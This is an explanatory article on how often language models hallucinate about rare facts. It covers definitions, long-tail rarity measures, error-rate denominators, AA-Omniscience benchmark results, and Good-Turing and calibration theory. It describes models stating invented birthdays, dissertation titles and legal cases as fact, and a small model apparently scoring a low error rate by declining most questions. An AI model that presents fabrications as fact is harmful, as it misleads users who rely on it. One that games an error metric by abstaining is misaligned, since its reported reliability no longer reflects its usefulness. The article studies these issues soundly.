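# Hallucination rates of language models on rare knowledge

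## What hallucination and rare knowledge mean

Language models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. They will answer questions on almost any subject, but they make more mistakes when the subject is little known. Albert Einstein's birthday, for example, appears many times in the text used to train a model, because it is in encyclopaedias, biographies, school worksheets and lists of people born on 14 March. A retired shopkeeper's birthday may have been printed only once, in a local obituary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. When a user asks for the shopkeeper's birthday, a model can reply that it does not know, or it can give a date. Any date would look plausible, but only one of the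 365 is right. The hallucination rate on rare knowledge measures how often models give wrong answers to questions about little-known facts like this one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same group, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, for the birthday of first author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

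### Hallucination, fabrication and ordinary error

In the strict sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model, presented as fact, that is false or invented. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes a looser definition from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm", but the word "misleading" is too vague for counting cases.

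A hallucination must be plausible, which excludes gibberish because it deceives nobody. The model must also present the statement as fact, which excludes a short story written on request. This second condition also excludes an openly declared guess, though less clearly. "I would guess 1931" is false if the year was 1934, but the model has warned the reader. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting every answer into correct, incorrect or abstaining leaves no proper place for such a reply.

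A fabrication is a hallucination that invents the thing it describes, such as a court case that never existed, rather than a false detail about something real, such as a person's birthday. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that contained invented cases, which they had believed to be genuine. Models also commonly invent scholarly works. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all of which sounded like computer science and none of which was right. The field does not use the term consistently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats "fabrication" as another name for "confabulation", meaning any answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it, so that the answer tends to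 change from one attempt to the next. Under that broader definition, the three wrong birthdays would also be fabrications, even though they concern a real man.

Models also make ordinary errors that have little to do with knowledge, such as misspelling a word, getting arithmetic wrong or miscounting letters. The line between these and hallucinations is not always obvious. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. They classify this as hallucination, but trace it to models reading text as chunks of several letters, called tokens, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly, presumably without having read anything more about the word. Rarity doesn't explain these miscounts, so it makes more sense to treat them separately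 from wrong birthdays.

### Contradicting a document and misstating the world

Hallucination rates on rare knowledge concern false statements about the world, such as naming the wrong birthplace for a minor nineteenth-century painter when the user has supplied no source. A checker has to research the painter to find the error. A model can also contradict a source it was given, for example by summarizing a contract's thirty-day notice period as sixty days, and anyone with the contract can see that error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps an older terminology that calls the contract error intrinsic and the painter error extrinsic. It also lists two rival schemes from widely cited surveys. One separates faithfulness from factuality, and the other sorts errors by whether they conflict with the user's input, the surrounding context or established fact.

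Researchers disagree about what "the world" should mean in such a definition. Bang and colleagues want to judge an extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data, and they reserve the word "factuality" for agreement with outside sources of truth. On their view, a model that repeats a myth from its training text has a factuality problem but is not hallucinating. They prefer this test because facts change and some are disputed, while the training data stay fixed. But outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so they can't apply the test, and learning that a wrong date came from a bad web page doesn't help someone who relies on it. Defining hallucination by truth is therefore the workable choice for most published measurements. The choice probably matters less for obscure subjects, because popular myths tend to be about popular subjects.

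### What a model knows and when it declines

An abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as a refusal, "I don't know," or sometimes a request for more context. Abstaining prevents a hallucination but adds no knowledge, as Bang and colleagues point out, so a model's hallucination rate can fall while its knowledge stays the same.

Knowledge here means parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) without running a search or reading a supplied document. A chatbot that looks up a date in a shopkeeper's obituary shows that it can search, but not whether the date was in its weights.

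Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Head-to-Tail* that nobody can directly query the knowledge in a model's weights, and that a model that answers wrongly may never have absorbed the fact, or may have absorbed it but failed to recall it. Testers therefore ask short, simply worded questions, invite the model to say "unsure", and treat correct answers as an approximation of what it knows. This is reasonable, but a hallucination does not prove that the fact was missing from the training text or even from the weights.

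### Why knowledge has a long tail

People mostly write about what others already care about. A successful film gets reviews, interviews, plot summaries and articles in forty languages. All of these repeat its title, many name its director, and each makes further coverage more likely. A film that ran for a week in one city, by contrast, gets only a listing. Much the same happens with people, towns, chemical compounds and court cases. In most bodies of knowledge, a few subjects account for a large share of all mentions, and an enormous number of subjects share the rest.

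The film database IMDb gives an idea of the proportions. Sun and colleagues ranked its titles from most to fewest user votes and divided them into three groups, each with a third of all votes. The first group had 767 titles, the second had 4,113, and the last had about 7.5 million, or 99.9% of the catalogue. A title in the top group had, on average, nearly ten thousand times as many votes as one in the bottom group.

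The well-known, middling and little-known parts of a body of facts are usually called its head, torso and tail. Researchers have to state how they measure rarity because the measure affects how the facts are divided. Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. They had no votes to use there, so they ranked subjects by how much the database recorded about them. This put 83% of subjects in the tail and almost 16% in the torso. Other researchers draw the lines in other places, so "tail" can mean different things in different tests.

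A rare fact can be simple and still be hard for a model, because nothing else in the language predicts it. The shopkeeper's birthday is as simple as Einstein's. A model can form the plural of a noun that was rare in its training text, because English plurals follow a pattern, but no pattern links a person's name to a date of birth, so a model that has not retained the date can only guess. Capital cities are just as arbitrary, but Kalai and colleagues observe that all of them appear repeatedly in training text. Their examples of facts that may occur only once include obituary dates and details from town meeting notes.

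### Measures of rarity

The relevant quantity is how often a fact appeared during a model's training. Researchers can estimate this in several ways, all of which can mislead.

**Mentions in training text.** Counting mentions in the training text comes closest to the quantity wanted, but a reliable count is hard to get even for someone who has the text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name misses sentences that say only "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also brings in the city. The researchers instead tagged mentions throughout English Wikipedia, using its hyperlinks, software that matches names to database entries, and software that works out what pronouns and phrases like "the team" refer to. This gave them about 400 million mentions, of which only 115 million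 came from the hyperlinks. The two software steps took eight high-end processors five days. The training text of the open model OLMo-2 is about a thousand times larger, so at that pace the same processors would need about fifteen years to process it.

**Wikipedia page views.** View counts are appealing largely because they are public, easy to collect and available for every page. But truly obscure subjects usually have no page, and so no count. Even many of the things people ask chatbots about have no page. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) extracted names of people, products, places and other things from a million real conversations, and 52% of the names it kept had no Wikipedia page. A test built on page views is therefore limited to subjects that are already somewhat famous.

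**Links in a knowledge graph.** A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example a film, "directed by", and a person. To estimate how well known a subject is, one can count the facts the graph holds about it or use the links around it. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts sitelinks in the knowledge graph Wikidata, which connect a subject to its Wikipedia pages in different languages. Bang and colleagues similarly score how central each Wikipedia page is in the network of links. A graph like Wikidata gives every subject a unique identifier, so two people with the same name are not confused. However, Sun and colleagues note that even the largest graphs are sparse on unpopular subjects. A low count may mean only that no editor has filled in the entry.

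**Perplexity** measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. It is higher when the model gives lower probability to each successive token. Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to compute the perplexity of names without any surrounding text, and took a high value as a sign that the name is rare. This works for anything with a name and doesn't require a page, a database entry or access to the training text. But it measures how predictable the name is, not how well known its bearer is, so an unknown man called James Wilson would pass for a familiar subject because his first name and surname are both common. Zhao and colleagues removed names with more than one meaning, which helps with the obvious cases.

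Citation counts are a natural choice for academic papers, since each citation is a written mention of the paper, usually with its title and authors. But they miss mentions outside the scholarly literature. Kalai and colleagues note that a paper's details also appear on personal web pages, curricula vitae, publication servers and announcements of talks. A paper with no citations may still be mentioned by title in half a dozen places.

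Most tests use a subject's fame, measured by page views, graph links or citation counts, to infer how often a model met it in training. They do this because the training data are not accessible, as Ni and colleagues say of their own experiments. Tests that report more errors on rarer knowledge have therefore usually observed more errors on less famous subjects. The inference is reasonable on average, since subjects that are read about a lot are usually written about a lot too, but it can be badly wrong for a single subject. Developers filter their text, remove duplicates and may repeat sources they trust, and view counts don't reflect any of this. A singer who became famous last month has high page views but may be absent from the training data of a model trained last year. A very new subject may also have too few votes or other figures to be ranked fairly, so Sun and colleagues dropped recent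 entries from their film, book and academic data.

### Rare facts and rare subjects

A fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on the 2012 film *John Carter*, and for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. GPT-4 got both wrong, but the errors need different explanations. Singh's profession, visual effects, is an ordinary sort of fact, but few people have heard of him, so the model may have had almost nothing to go on. Trinity is famous, and the model had a great deal of text about it, but not much of it says that the college is paired with Churchill College, Cambridge.

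A fact about a subject cannot appear in more texts than the subject does, because any text that states the fact has to refer to the subject somehow. Every fact about an obscure person is therefore rare, including the person's name and job. Facts about a famous person can be common or rare. Many texts give Einstein's birthday, but the rent he paid in a given year may be recorded in only one archive.

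Measuring only how well known the subject is would class Einstein's rent as common knowledge along with his birthday. Ni and colleagues instead count the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer, such as a film and its director. This is closer to measuring how common the fact itself is, although an article can mention two names without stating how they are connected. Sun and colleagues also tried sorting questions by how common the relation is, with "born in" at the top and "sister college of" near the bottom. They point out that when a database records an unusual relation, the subject is often famous, so there is more text about it to learn from. A list of questions about rare relations can therefore be mostly about well-known subjects.

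## What is counted and what it is divided by

A test of factual questions usually classifies each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or an abstention. Let c, p, i and a be the number of each, which add up to the number of questions asked. A partially correct answer agrees with the truth but is too vague or too detailed. Many tests don't have this category, so p is zero.

The three usual error rates count the same wrong answers but divide them by different totals. The table applies them to two invented models that were each asked 100 questions. Model A got 40 right, got 30 wrong, and abstained on 30. Model B got 80 right, got 15 wrong, and abstained on 5.

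| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 40% | 80% |
| Overall error rate | i / (c + p + i + a) | 30% | 15% |
| Attempted error rate | i / (c + p + i) | 43% | 16% |
| Non-correct error rate | i / (p + i + a) | 50% | 75% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 10 | 65 |

Model A failed to answer 60 questions correctly, giving wrong answers to 30 and abstaining on the rest. Model B failed on 20, giving wrong answers to 15 and abstaining on the rest. B makes half as many errors as A, but its non-correct error rate (wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly) is 75%, against 50% for A.

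The overall error rate is the one to use for predicting how many false answers a model will give to a batch of questions. The attempted error rate is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given, since abstentions no longer matter. The non-correct error rate describes how a model behaves when it does not produce the right answer, which helps a developer who wants it to admit ignorance more often. The net score combines knowledge and error by subtracting one point for each wrong answer, though a tester can choose a different penalty.

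The non-correct error rate can be misleading in a comparison of common and rare facts. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions about famous films correctly, gets 4 wrong and abstains on 1. On 100 questions about obscure films, it gets 20 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 40. It gives ten times as many wrong answers about the obscure films, and its attempted error rate rises from 4% to 67%. But its non-correct error rate falls from 80% to 50%, because it abstains on half of the obscure-film questions it doesn't get right and only one in five of the famous-film ones. The 80% is also based on only five questions, so changing one response could move it by 20 points.

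Readers can often calculate a measure that a tester has not published. The net score is accuracy minus the overall error rate, multiplied by 100. The non-correct error rate is the overall error rate divided by the share of questions that the model did not get right. For model B, this is 15% divided by 20%, or 75%. Both formulas hold however many partial answers there are. The attempted error rate is harder to recover because it depends on how the remaining responses split between partial answers and abstentions.

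### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares language models, publishes the non-correct error rate as its "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test behind it. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models had to answer without tools or documents.

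The researchers wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they used an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write them. The agent took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources, wrote questions about them, and revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. People reviewed and validated the results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 could favour models from the same family, and that the questions are all in English and lean towards sources from English-speaking countries.

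Some of the example questions in the grading instructions are very obscure. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case in the Arkansas Supreme Court (Faulkner County). Another asks which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first accepted an empty list as a particular setting in one function. The researchers did not measure how often each fact appears in training text or sort the questions by any other measure of rarity. They tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure that the final set was hard. A question can be hard because few texts contain the answer, because it requires an exact version number, or because two legal provisions are easy to confuse. The test therefore measures errors on hard questions, many of which probably concern rare facts, but it can't show how the error rate changes as facts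 become rarer. Its error rates also don't apply to the easier questions that people mostly ask.

The model is told to give just the answer, but to make it clear if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It isn't told the size of the penalty or how confident it should be before answering. A second model then compares each response with the reference answer and assigns it to one of the four groups. For the launch this was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models tested.

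Under the grading rules, if a model writes that it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader should record an abstention, even though Ginet is correct. A guess declared this way therefore carries no penalty. The answer "25" is partially correct when the reference is 24.8, but "1.5" is wrong when the reference is NumPy version 1.5.0. This distinction affects the non-correct error rate because partially correct answers count only in its denominator.

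### The launch results of November 2025

Of the 36 models tested, only Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 had a net score above zero. The others gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. The table shows four of the models. Artificial Analysis published the accuracies, the non-correct error rates and the first net score. The other figures follow from these.

| Model | Accuracy | Non-correct error rate | Overall error rate | Net score |
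|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about ten more questions in every hundred, a difference that an accuracy table would not show. Jackson and colleagues also found that among models with public weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower non-correct error rates.

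Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest non-correct error rate, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the models with less knowledge but higher reliability. This reliability reflects its willingness to abstain and doesn't mean that the answers it gave were trustworthy. It was wrong on 22% of the questions and right on only 16%. The lowest attempt rate of any model was 42%. If that was Haiku's rate, as the other figures suggest, about 52% of its answers were wrong.

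In its launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis described the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. The paper's formula also includes partial answers in the denominator. The announcement lists Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, while the paper lists 26%. Leaving out partial answers would raise the rate by a point or two, which may explain the mismatch.

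A model that abstained from every question would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth of the 36. Its overall and non-correct error rates would both have been 0%, the best possible, and its attempted error rate would have been undefined, since it made no attempts. Jackson and colleagues mention this limitation and point out that no model came close to abstaining every time. However, in August 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest non-correct error rate, at 1%. It was therefore wrong on at most 1% of all questions, and because accuracy closely follows size, it probably achieved this by declining most of them. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, led on both accuracy (65%) and net score at the time.

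### The revision of October 2026

By autumn 2026 the strongest models were answering about two-thirds of the original questions correctly. Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions are harder, so a lower score on it than on the original does not mean that a model got worse.

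The company now includes the test in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, as two separate parts. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the non-correct error rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would receive no points for accuracy but all 5 for its error rate. GPT-5 (high), with the figures it had at launch, would receive 3.9 points for accuracy and just under 1 for its error rate, a slightly lower total than the model that declined every question.

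At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%. Its net score was 46. The difference between the two figures is its overall error rate, 22%, or about 660 wrong answers to 3,000 questions. Dividing 22% by the 32% of questions that it did not get right gives a non-correct error rate of about 69%, which is a share of those questions and not of all 3,000. Since the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

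The attempted error rate is about 24% if there were no partial answers, and an earlier result suggests that partial answers would barely change it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions, got 67.2% of all the questions right and had a non-correct error rate of 72.6%. So 23.8% of its responses were wrong and about 2.4% were partially correct. A similar share of partial answers on the new version would still give an attempted error rate of about 24%.

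The same results show that a small change in a model's answers can have a large effect on the non-correct error rate. Fable 5, the previous model, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a non-correct error rate of 63.6%, so its overall error rate was 22.0%. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 more questions right in every hundred and 1.8 more wrong, so its net score was unchanged, but its non-correct error rate was nine points higher. The new model abstained less and got about half of the additional answers right. The additional wrong answers increased the numerator, while the additional correct answers reduced the denominator.

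Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google, had the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, and a non-correct error rate of 11%. If C is its accuracy as a fraction, its overall error rate is 0.11 × (1 − C). The net score is accuracy minus the overall error rate, so C − 0.11 × (1 − C) = 0.54, which gives an accuracy of about 59%. The overall error rate is then between 4% and 5%, and the attempted error rate is about 7%, again leaving aside partial answers.

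| Model, version 1.1 | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Attempted error rate | Non-correct error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |

Out of 3,000 questions, Fable 5.1 would get about 280 more right than Carbon and about 520 more wrong. Carbon does much better on all three error rates, so the choice of denominator here changes the size of the gap but not the order of the models.

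A high net score does not necessarily mean a low hallucination rate, however. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) carried a headline calling Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it led on net score. But Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had a non-correct error rate of 4%, compared with Carbon's 11%. Argon made fewer errors than Carbon but also answered fewer questions correctly. It was not among the top three on net score, so its score was at most 46, and the same calculation puts its accuracy below 50%.

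The Claude results may reflect more than one model's knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's service sent any request flagged by its safety system to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index. Most were scientific questions, and some came from AA-Omniscience. The November entry for Fable 5.1 is also labelled "fallback", so another model may have supplied a few of its answers.

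Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5.1. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy in version 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A ranking on accuracy alone does not show how often either model is wrong.

### Questions, claims, responses, subjects and references

AA-Omniscience can count questions because each has one short answer. When a model writes a biography or a reading list, the response contains many statements, so the tester has to decide what counts as one error.

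Suppose a model writes ten biographies with ten factual claims in each, and ten of the hundred claims are false. The error rate per claim is 10%. The share of responses with at least one false claim depends on how the errors are distributed. It is 100% if every biography contains one, and 10% if a single biography contains all ten. Longer responses also have more chances to include a false claim. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 45% of responses with thirty claims will contain at least one.

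Artificial Analysis publishes both kinds of count for GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents. The test measures reading rather than parametric knowledge, but the arithmetic is the same. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about thirteen each. One score averages the share of criteria that an answer meets, and the other counts only answers that meet all of them. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the rest, would meet all thirteen only about half the time. Artificial Analysis also scores a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which one material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This makes sense for a legal brief, which a single invented case can ruin. The rate per claim is more informative for background reading, where a user might rely on only one or two statements.

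Counting claims raises two problems that short questions avoid. A tester has to decide whether "born in Leeds in 1931" is one claim or two. There is also no fixed list of questions, so abstentions aren't counted. If a response omits a painter's birthplace, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the information or left it out for brevity, and a cautious three-sentence response can have a lower error rate than a much more useful one of thirty sentences.

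Counting by subject gives each person, place or film the same weight, even though models usually write more about famous subjects. For example, if a model makes 40 claims about a famous painter and 2 are false, its error rate for that painter is 5%. If it makes 5 claims about an obscure painter and 3 are false, the rate is 60%. The average of the two rates is 32.5%, but the error rate over all 45 claims is only 11%, because most of the claims are about the famous painter.

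The number of subjects also matters when a test asks several short questions about each one. A model whose training data never mentioned a certain shopkeeper will probably fail questions about his birthday, birthplace and occupation. A hundred questions about twenty people therefore provide less evidence than a hundred questions about a hundred people, and a margin of error calculated as if every question were independent will be too narrow.

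For citations, the natural unit is the reference, but a reference can be wrong in more than one way. In a list of ten, two papers might not exist, and three more might be real papers with the wrong year. The fabrication rate is then 20%, while the share of references with any error is 50%. If the unit is the response, the whole list counts as one failure. If the unit is the claim, an invented paper might add four or five errors, for details such as its authors, title, journal and year, although a reader who looks for it will find only that it does not exist.

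### Averages over items and over categories

Most tests contain several categories, such as topics or levels of rarity, which are seldom equal in size. A tester can pool all the questions, so that each has the same weight, or calculate a rate for each category and average those. The two methods can rank models differently. If a test has 900 questions about well-known films and 100 about little-known ones, pooling gives the well-known films 90% of the weight, while averaging the category rates gives them half.

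| Overall error rate | Well-known films (900) | Little-known films (100) | Average per item | Average per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 60% | 15% | 35% |
| Model Y | 15% | 30% | 16.5% | 22.5% |

X gives 150 wrong answers in total and Y gives 165, so X is better when the results are averaged per item. Y is clearly better when they are averaged per category, because little-known films, where it has the advantage, then count for half of the result. The per-item average is the right one if people ask about the two kinds of film in a ratio of nine to one. For measuring errors on rare knowledge, the little-known column alone is more useful than either average.

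How a tester picks the questions has a similar effect. A random sample of titles from the IMDb catalogue would come almost entirely from the tail, whereas a sample weighted by user votes would include about a third from each of Sun and colleagues' three groups.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives each of its four categories a quarter of the weight, however many tasks it contains. AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a scientific computing test with 70 tasks, each count for 15% of the index, so one Terminal-Bench-Science task has about 43 times the weight of one AA-Omniscience question. AA-Omniscience's own net score instead pools all questions, so larger domains count for more. This can affect the ranking, since Jackson and colleagues found that models' results vary a lot by domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came seventh in science, engineering and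 mathematics but sixteenth overall.

For the non-correct error rate, the two averages can differ even when every category has the same number of questions, because the number the model fails to answer correctly can still vary. The model asked 100 questions about famous films and 100 about obscure ones failed to answer 5 of the famous questions correctly, and 4 of those 5 were wrong answers, a rate of 80%. For the obscure questions, it was 40 out of 80, or 50%. The two rates average to 65%, but pooling the questions gives 44 wrong answers out of 85, or 52%.

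## Theory: facts seen once in training

Counting the facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text is enough to estimate how often new text will contain a fact missing from the training text, even though nobody can list all the missing facts. Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in 2023 to derive a minimum hallucination rate for one kind of model. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026.

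### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded ten birds: five of species A, three of species B, and one each of C and D. The chance that the next bird will be of a species she hasn't recorded is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing method estimates it as the fraction of sightings whose species appears exactly once, which here is two out of ten, or 20%. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in a 1953 paper on species frequencies.

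Removing one of the ten sightings at random shows why the estimate works. The bird's species is missing from the other nine only if it was C or D, which happens two times in ten. The share of sightings whose species was seen only once is therefore how often a sighting would have been new to someone who had made all the others. The estimate works however common or rare each species is, as long as the sightings are independent and come from the same population. It does not give the number of missing species, since the remaining 20% could be two species or two thousand.

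Ten observations give only a rough estimate of the missing mass. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that, with 99% probability, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N) of the true value, where N is the number of observations. This margin is about 0.6 percentage points for a million observations but more than 100 points for ten, so with ten the guarantee doesn't exclude any possible value.

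When the method is applied to training text, each statement is a sighting and each fact is a species. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of statements, not by the number of different facts. In the bird example it is 20%, even though C and D are half of the four species. Likewise, a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays means that one birthday statement in five is the only one about that person. People whose birthdays are stated only once could make up well over a fifth of the people whose birthdays appear in the text.

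### The 2023 result

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, gives the example of a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Such a fact may well appear in only one place, and no rule can determine whether it is true. A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to new sentences like it, because people keep writing them. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but when the same model generates text, it will produce false reports of this kind.

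The result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, when a calibrated language model gives a group of statements the same probability, that probability matches their average frequency in real text. A model can be calibrated without being good, like a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day.

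Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, so about 20% of the statements in new text are missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to give at least about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in its training text, because otherwise its probabilities for the ones that are would be too high. It has no way to distinguish the true missing statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them. Nearly all the missing statements it generates will therefore be false, and its hallucination rate will be close to 20% or higher.

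Kalai and Vempala proved a general bound, which at 99% probability comes to

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 6.2 / √n

where n is the number of training documents. They assumed that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They also relaxed the last assumption in weaker versions of the result.

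For lunches, the ratio of true to false statements is tiny, because each person could have eaten many other things in other places. For birthdays, the ratio is 1 to 364, and 300 times that ratio is 0.82. The bound is therefore below zero unless the singleton rate is above 82%. At this level of confidence, the bound is almost useless for birthdays, even if birthdays met the other assumptions.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that their minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models can't be raised much in general. They described an algorithm that repeats facts from the training text most of the time and invents new statements at a rate equal to the singleton rate. It would be a poor language model, but it is very nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

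### From generating text to judging it

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues took a more general approach, comparing the task of generating true statements with the task of recognizing them. In the recognition task, half of the statements come from error-free training text, and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random. A judge has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can act as the judge. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

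generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that is above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training text that is.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a judge can make, the first of which is to accept a false statement. The model gives any false statement it accepts a probability above 1/E, so it generates that statement at least that often. But each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the recognition task, because the false statements share half of the task equally. Accepting false statements therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

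The judge can also reject true statements. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the recognition task. A perfectly calibrated model must assign 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones can account for at most V/E in total, since each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest of the 30% goes to false statements, so the generation error rate is at least 30% − V/E, or 2 × 15% − V/E.

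The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for a single unknown birthday. If the model has no information, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the recognition task, so its misclassification rate is 50%. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. If the model generates a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.73%.

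The reduction is useful because researchers already understand a lot about why classifiers fail. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, and sometimes the model can't represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second case with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", and then do the same for a sentence beginning with "He". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both and is wrong at least half the time across the two, however much training data it has.

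### Theorem 3 and its terms

Kalai and colleagues connect the reduction to the singleton rate by defining a setting they call arbitrary facts. Each training example is a question with either the correct answer or an abstention, which also counts as valid. Each question has a set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently for each question, so the answers to some questions give no clue to the others. Each answer can be written in only one way.

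The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. Theorem 3, which was Theorem 2 in the preprint, has a lower bound that holds with at least 99% probability for any method of training:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The error rate here is the overall error rate, which includes abstentions in the denominator and weights each question by how often it comes up.

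The term 2/W is the V/E of the reduction, with a 2 on top because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The term with N is a margin for chance, since the singleton rate only estimates the missing mass and some guesses will be lucky. Kalai and colleagues derive it in the supplement as 6 ln(300N)/√N, and the 35 is 6 ln 300, or 34.2, rounded up. The last term is miscalibration, as before.

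The main step of the proof uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers the model never saw. The answers to unseen questions can therefore be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. However the trained model classifies answers, its expected misclassification rate on those questions is 50%. Doubling this, as in the reduction, gives an overall error rate equal to the share of the text that answers unseen questions. This share is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

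Theorem 3 also has an upper bound. There is a perfectly calibrated model for which, again with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≤ sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N

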